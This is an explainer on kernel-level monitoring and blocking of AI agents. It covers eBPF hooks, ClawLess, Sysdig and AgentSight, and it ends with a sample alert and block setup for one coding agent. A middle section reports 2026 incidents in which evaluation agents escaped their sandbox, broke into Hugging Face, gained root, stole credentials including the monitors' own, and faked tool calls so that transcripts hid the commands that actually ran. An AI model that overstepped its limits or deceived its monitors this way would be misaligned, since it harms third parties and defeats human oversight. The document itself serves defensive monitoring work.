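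The operator also has to decide what happens to the agents when a check fails. The harness can block new commands until the monitor recovers, which avoids an unrecorded period but lets a monitoring fault stop all work. That is probably the right choice for an agent with access to customer data or production servers, but an alert is usually enough for one that edits code in a disposable virtual machine.

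## How is kernel monitoring used on AI agents today?

Operators use kernel events from agents to keep a record for later investigation, to raise an alert while the agent is running, and to block an action before it completes. Suppose an agent's script, report.py, tries to open a file in /srv/payroll. A record lets an investigator find the attempt next week. An alert reaches somebody within seconds or minutes, but by then the script has already opened the file. With a block, the kernel refuses to open the file and the script gets an error.

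Mistakes also have different consequences. An unnecessary record takes up disk space and a false alert wastes someone's time, but a false block stops legitimate work.

### Which hooks can refuse an operation

| Mechanism | What it can do |
|---|---|
| LSM hook | Refuse an operation by returning an error code |
| eBPF hook for a cgroup's network connections | Refuse a connection by address and port |
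| seccomp filter | Refuse a call by its number and register values, but not by file name |
| kprobe | Report; on kernels built with the option, also make certain functions fail |
| Tracepoint, fentry, fexit | Report only |
| auditd rule | Report only |

A monitor whose hooks can only report events can still kill the process. An eBPF program can send the kill signal itself, but the signal normally takes effect when the current system call ends, so a write or a short network message may already have gone through. If the collector decides in user space, the event must first pass through the buffer and the rules, and a script can send a small file in that time. Killing the process also doesn't undo what it has already done. Half-written files stay on the disk, and a background service may carry on with a job the agent gave it.

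*Breached in 86 seconds* (Sharma and Sedai, 2026), written for Microsoft, reconstructs an attack in which credentials left a Kubernetes cluster 86 seconds after a malicious package arrived in a container that served a model. An automatic kill might have stopped this, but a person reading an alert would almost certainly have been too slow.

### ClawLess

In April 2026, Lu, Wang and colleagues proposed *ClawLess*, a research design meant to block agents' actions. They assume that an agent can attack any security mechanism and that something it reads online will eventually turn it malicious, so they treat the agent and all the software in its container as hostile. They also assume that gVisor and the hardware have no vulnerabilities, though they admit that no such software or hardware exists. They leave out denial-of-service attacks, processor flaws such as Spectre, and bugs in the software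 the agent uses.

An operator writes policies about which files, processes and sockets the agent may read, write or execute. A solver checks that a configuration obeys them, and a compiler translates them into rules for system calls. Policies can also depend on what the agent did earlier:

Read ∈ P(*e<sub>f</sub>*, Agent, *t*) ⇒ □ ¬(Write ∈ P(*e<sub>s</sub>*, Agent))

Here *e<sub>f</sub>* is a sensitive file, *e<sub>s</sub>* is an outgoing socket, P is the set of permissions and □ means "at all future times". Under this rule, an agent that has read the file may never write to the socket again. This is less restrictive than cutting off the network from the start. But an agent with a remote model needs the network for every step, so the rule would end the session unless it exempted the model provider, which would then receive the file's contents. For credentials, ClawLess has a separate permission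 that lets an agent refer to a key without reading it.

ClawLess attaches an eBPF program to the tracepoint at the start of every system call. The program reads the call's number and jumps to a handler for that call. The handler for `read`, for example, looks up the file's path in a map and checks it against the policy. The operator can replace a handler without stopping the agent.

However, a tracepoint can't refuse a call, and Lu and colleagues don't explain how ClawLess refuses calls. gVisor could, because it handles the agent's calls itself, but an eBPF program on the host would then normally see gVisor's calls instead of the agent's. The paper doesn't address this either.

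The paper also has no evaluation, so it gives no figures for attacks stopped, legitimate work refused or time added. Its claim to enforce "formally verified policies" applies to the logic of the policies, and nobody has verified the code that enforces them.

### Sysdig AI Defense

Sysdig AI Defense is a commercial product for monitoring and controlling agents. According to the company's announcement, reported by Help Net Security, the product checks each action against the customer's policy, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for human approval. If a forbidden action gets past the check, the product kills the process.

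Sysdig's announcement gives no test results or false-alarm rate to support these claims, and it doesn't name the hooks that do the blocking. An eBPF program has to return a result immediately, so the part that waits for a person probably runs inside the harness, which Sysdig says it also monitors. The kill action has the limits described above.

Policies begin in alert mode, and the customer turns on blocking later. Starting with alerts is sensible because AI Defense builds on Falco, and King and colleagues found that Falco's default rules flagged every harmless Claude Code session. Sysdig also says the product considers what a credential gives access to, so it treats reading a key to a test system as less serious than reading one that controls production. If this works, it could remove many false alarms, since the two reads are identical at the kernel level.

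### Alibaba's AgentSight

Alibaba's monitor has the same name as the research system by Zheng and colleagues but is a separate project. It is part of ANOLISA, a version of Alibaba's Anolis OS for servers that run agents. A different ANOLISA component, Agent Sec Core, handles sandboxing and security decisions.

Alibaba Cloud's *How to use AgentSight* describes a tool that finds known agents, including Claude Code and Codex, and uses eBPF to record their model calls, token use (the amount of text processed) and process command lines. It also detects 18 kinds of session interruption, such as rate limits and infinite loops. The documentation describes no way to block an action, and it doesn't list file opens or connections among the recorded events. If an agent ran `python3 report.py`, the tool would record the command, but probably not that the script opened `data.csv` or connected to `203.0.113.7`.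 It seems more useful for controlling costs and fixing failed sessions than for investigating data theft.

Several defaults need attention:

- The tool captures model calls only to listed domains, which by default are those of OpenAI and Alibaba's own model service. An operator who runs Claude Code with Anthropic's service has to add that domain.
- A custom configuration file replaces the built-in rules, so adding one agent can stop the tool from finding the others.
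- The dashboard, which displays conversation histories, listens on all network interfaces. It requires a login token, but binding it to 127.0.0.1 is safer.
- The main database holds 200 MB and then deletes its oldest rows.

Alibaba Cloud's *Agent observation*, which documents a hosted version, says that the service deletes data after seven days.

### What investigators used in the 2026 incidents

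In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), and later a technical timeline. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the timeline. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked on OpenAI's premises to examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

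| Report | Records described | Host or kernel telemetry | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Agents' actions and reasoning, files they left behind, alerts from a "cybersecurity monitoring tool" | Kernel events not mentioned; "additional host-level sensors" are part of the fix | About 11.5 days from outside access on 8 July to the alert on 19 July |
| Hugging Face | "Security telemetry", agents' logs from a sandbox they had used, logs from its own nodes, API and containers | Not stated | Not stated; the agents were inside for about 2.5 days |
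| Wijk and colleagues | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 transcripts | Not among the main sources | Outside the investigation's scope |

Anthropic has also disclosed that its models reached other companies' production systems during evaluations, according to Help Net Security. The article doesn't say which records Anthropic used or how long detection took.

None of these accounts describes an incident that was found or explained using kernel events. Kernel events may still have helped, because server security tools often collect them and Hugging Face's node logs could have included some.

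More telemetry would not have solved all of OpenAI's problems. On 27 June, its monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to the evaluation, but they decided not to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed signs. Even after the alert on 19 July, responders took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents gained root on a host machine and read stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors.

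OpenAI now expects staff to pause a run if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. It also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made this assessment after it knew what to look for.

A kernel monitor might have helped most on an internal server that supplied software packages. The agents used this server to exchange messages and reach the internet, which on their own machines would have looked like traffic to an approved address. But they also got the server to run commands for them. A package server normally runs few programs, so an unexpected one is a good reason for an alert. Elastic makes a similar argument about Hugging Face's data-processing machines and says its existing rules cover the behaviour seen there. But Elastic matched its rules to the attack afterwards,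 so this doesn't show that they would have raised an alarm in time.

The transcripts provide the best argument for a separate kernel record. Wijk and colleagues found faked tool calls in at least 96 of them, about 7%. The agents had replaced part of the software that runs commands, so a transcript could show one command while another ran. In one of the agents' tests, a command that should have printed "REAL" printed "SPOOFTEST". All the fakes the researchers noticed were small tests like this.

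OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the faked calls, unless OpenAI means only that the stored logs were not edited.

Comparing the transcript with `execve` events could have exposed a substituted command, provided the agents couldn't alter those events too. At least two agents had gained root on the virtual machine that contained their sandbox, so a recorder on that machine would have had to send its events elsewhere before they gained root.

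### A modest setup for one coding agent

Suppose Ana's coding agent runs in a Docker container on a Linux server, with its project at /work. The container has no administrator rights on the host, no Docker socket and no cloud keys. A collector on the host records events from the container's cgroup. The choices below are reasonable starting points, but nobody has tested them together.

| Event | What to keep |
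|---|---|
| Process start and exit | Time, parent, program path, command line, exit status |
| File open | Resolved path, inode, whether for reading or writing |
| File deletion or rename | Both paths |
| Connection attempt | Address, port, result |
| Dropped events | Running total |

The table leaves out reads and writes to keep the volume down. The package server and any proxy should keep their own logs, since an agent can use either to reach other machines.

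Two alert rules are enough to begin with:

| Alert when a program in the container | Likely false alarms | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| opens a private key or a `.env` file | `git push` over SSH reads a key, and the project's tests load `.env` | Give the agent a key for one repository, exempt SSH's use of that key, and put dummy values in `.env` |
| connects to anything except the model provider, package server and Git server | Documentation lookups, tests that call outside services, a provider's change of address | Use a proxy and list host names instead of addresses |

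Neither rule fires merely because the agent installs a package. Sharma and Sedai describe such installs in running containers as routine noise.

For the refusal rule, Ana needs an action that is dangerous and that her agent should never need. On many cloud servers, any program can ask a metadata service at 169.254.169.254 for temporary credentials, and the agents in the Hugging Face incident obtained some this way. The following eBPF program refuses connections to that address:

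```c
SEC("cgroup/connect4")
int block_metadata(struct bpf_sock_addr *ctx)
{
    /* 169.254.169.254 */
    if (ctx->user_ip4 == bpf_htonl(0xA9FEA9FE))
        return 0;   /* refuse the connection */
    return 1;       /* allow it */
}
```

The loader attaches the program to the container's cgroup. The kernel copies the address before the program runs, so another thread can't change it after the check. If the cloud provider also offers the service over IPv6, the IPv6 address needs its own rule. The program can't stop another server from fetching the credentials on the agent's behalf.

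Cloud software often tries this address automatically when it finds no other credentials, so refused attempts should be logged without paging anyone. The harness should also send the agent a message that the refusal is deliberate, because OpenAI found that its models probed their surroundings especially often when expected tools or internet access didn't work.

When an alert looks serious, `docker pause` is usually better than killing the agent because it freezes every process in the container but keeps their memory for the investigation. Ana should decide in advance who may do this, including at weekends. The Hugging Face attack took place mostly over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts to reach a responder within minutes on any day.

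The collector sends each event to a separate log server through an account that can only add records. Six months is a sensible time to keep these records. OpenAI traced the earliest related file on its package server to 20 April, 90 days before the alert that led it to stop the runs. At 500,000 events a day of 200 bytes each, six months of records take up about 18 GB.

Captured prompts need stricter treatment, in a separate encrypted store and without the request headers that carry API keys. Keeping them for 30 days is long enough to cover a delay like OpenAI's 11.5 days, and investigators can copy a suspicious session into a case file before it expires. The agent has no access to the store. Ana may read her own sessions. Two named incident responders may also read them during an investigation, and the store logs each time they do.

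Responders who plan to analyse the logs with a language model should test it beforehand. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safety filters rejected the attack data, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. The switch also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company.
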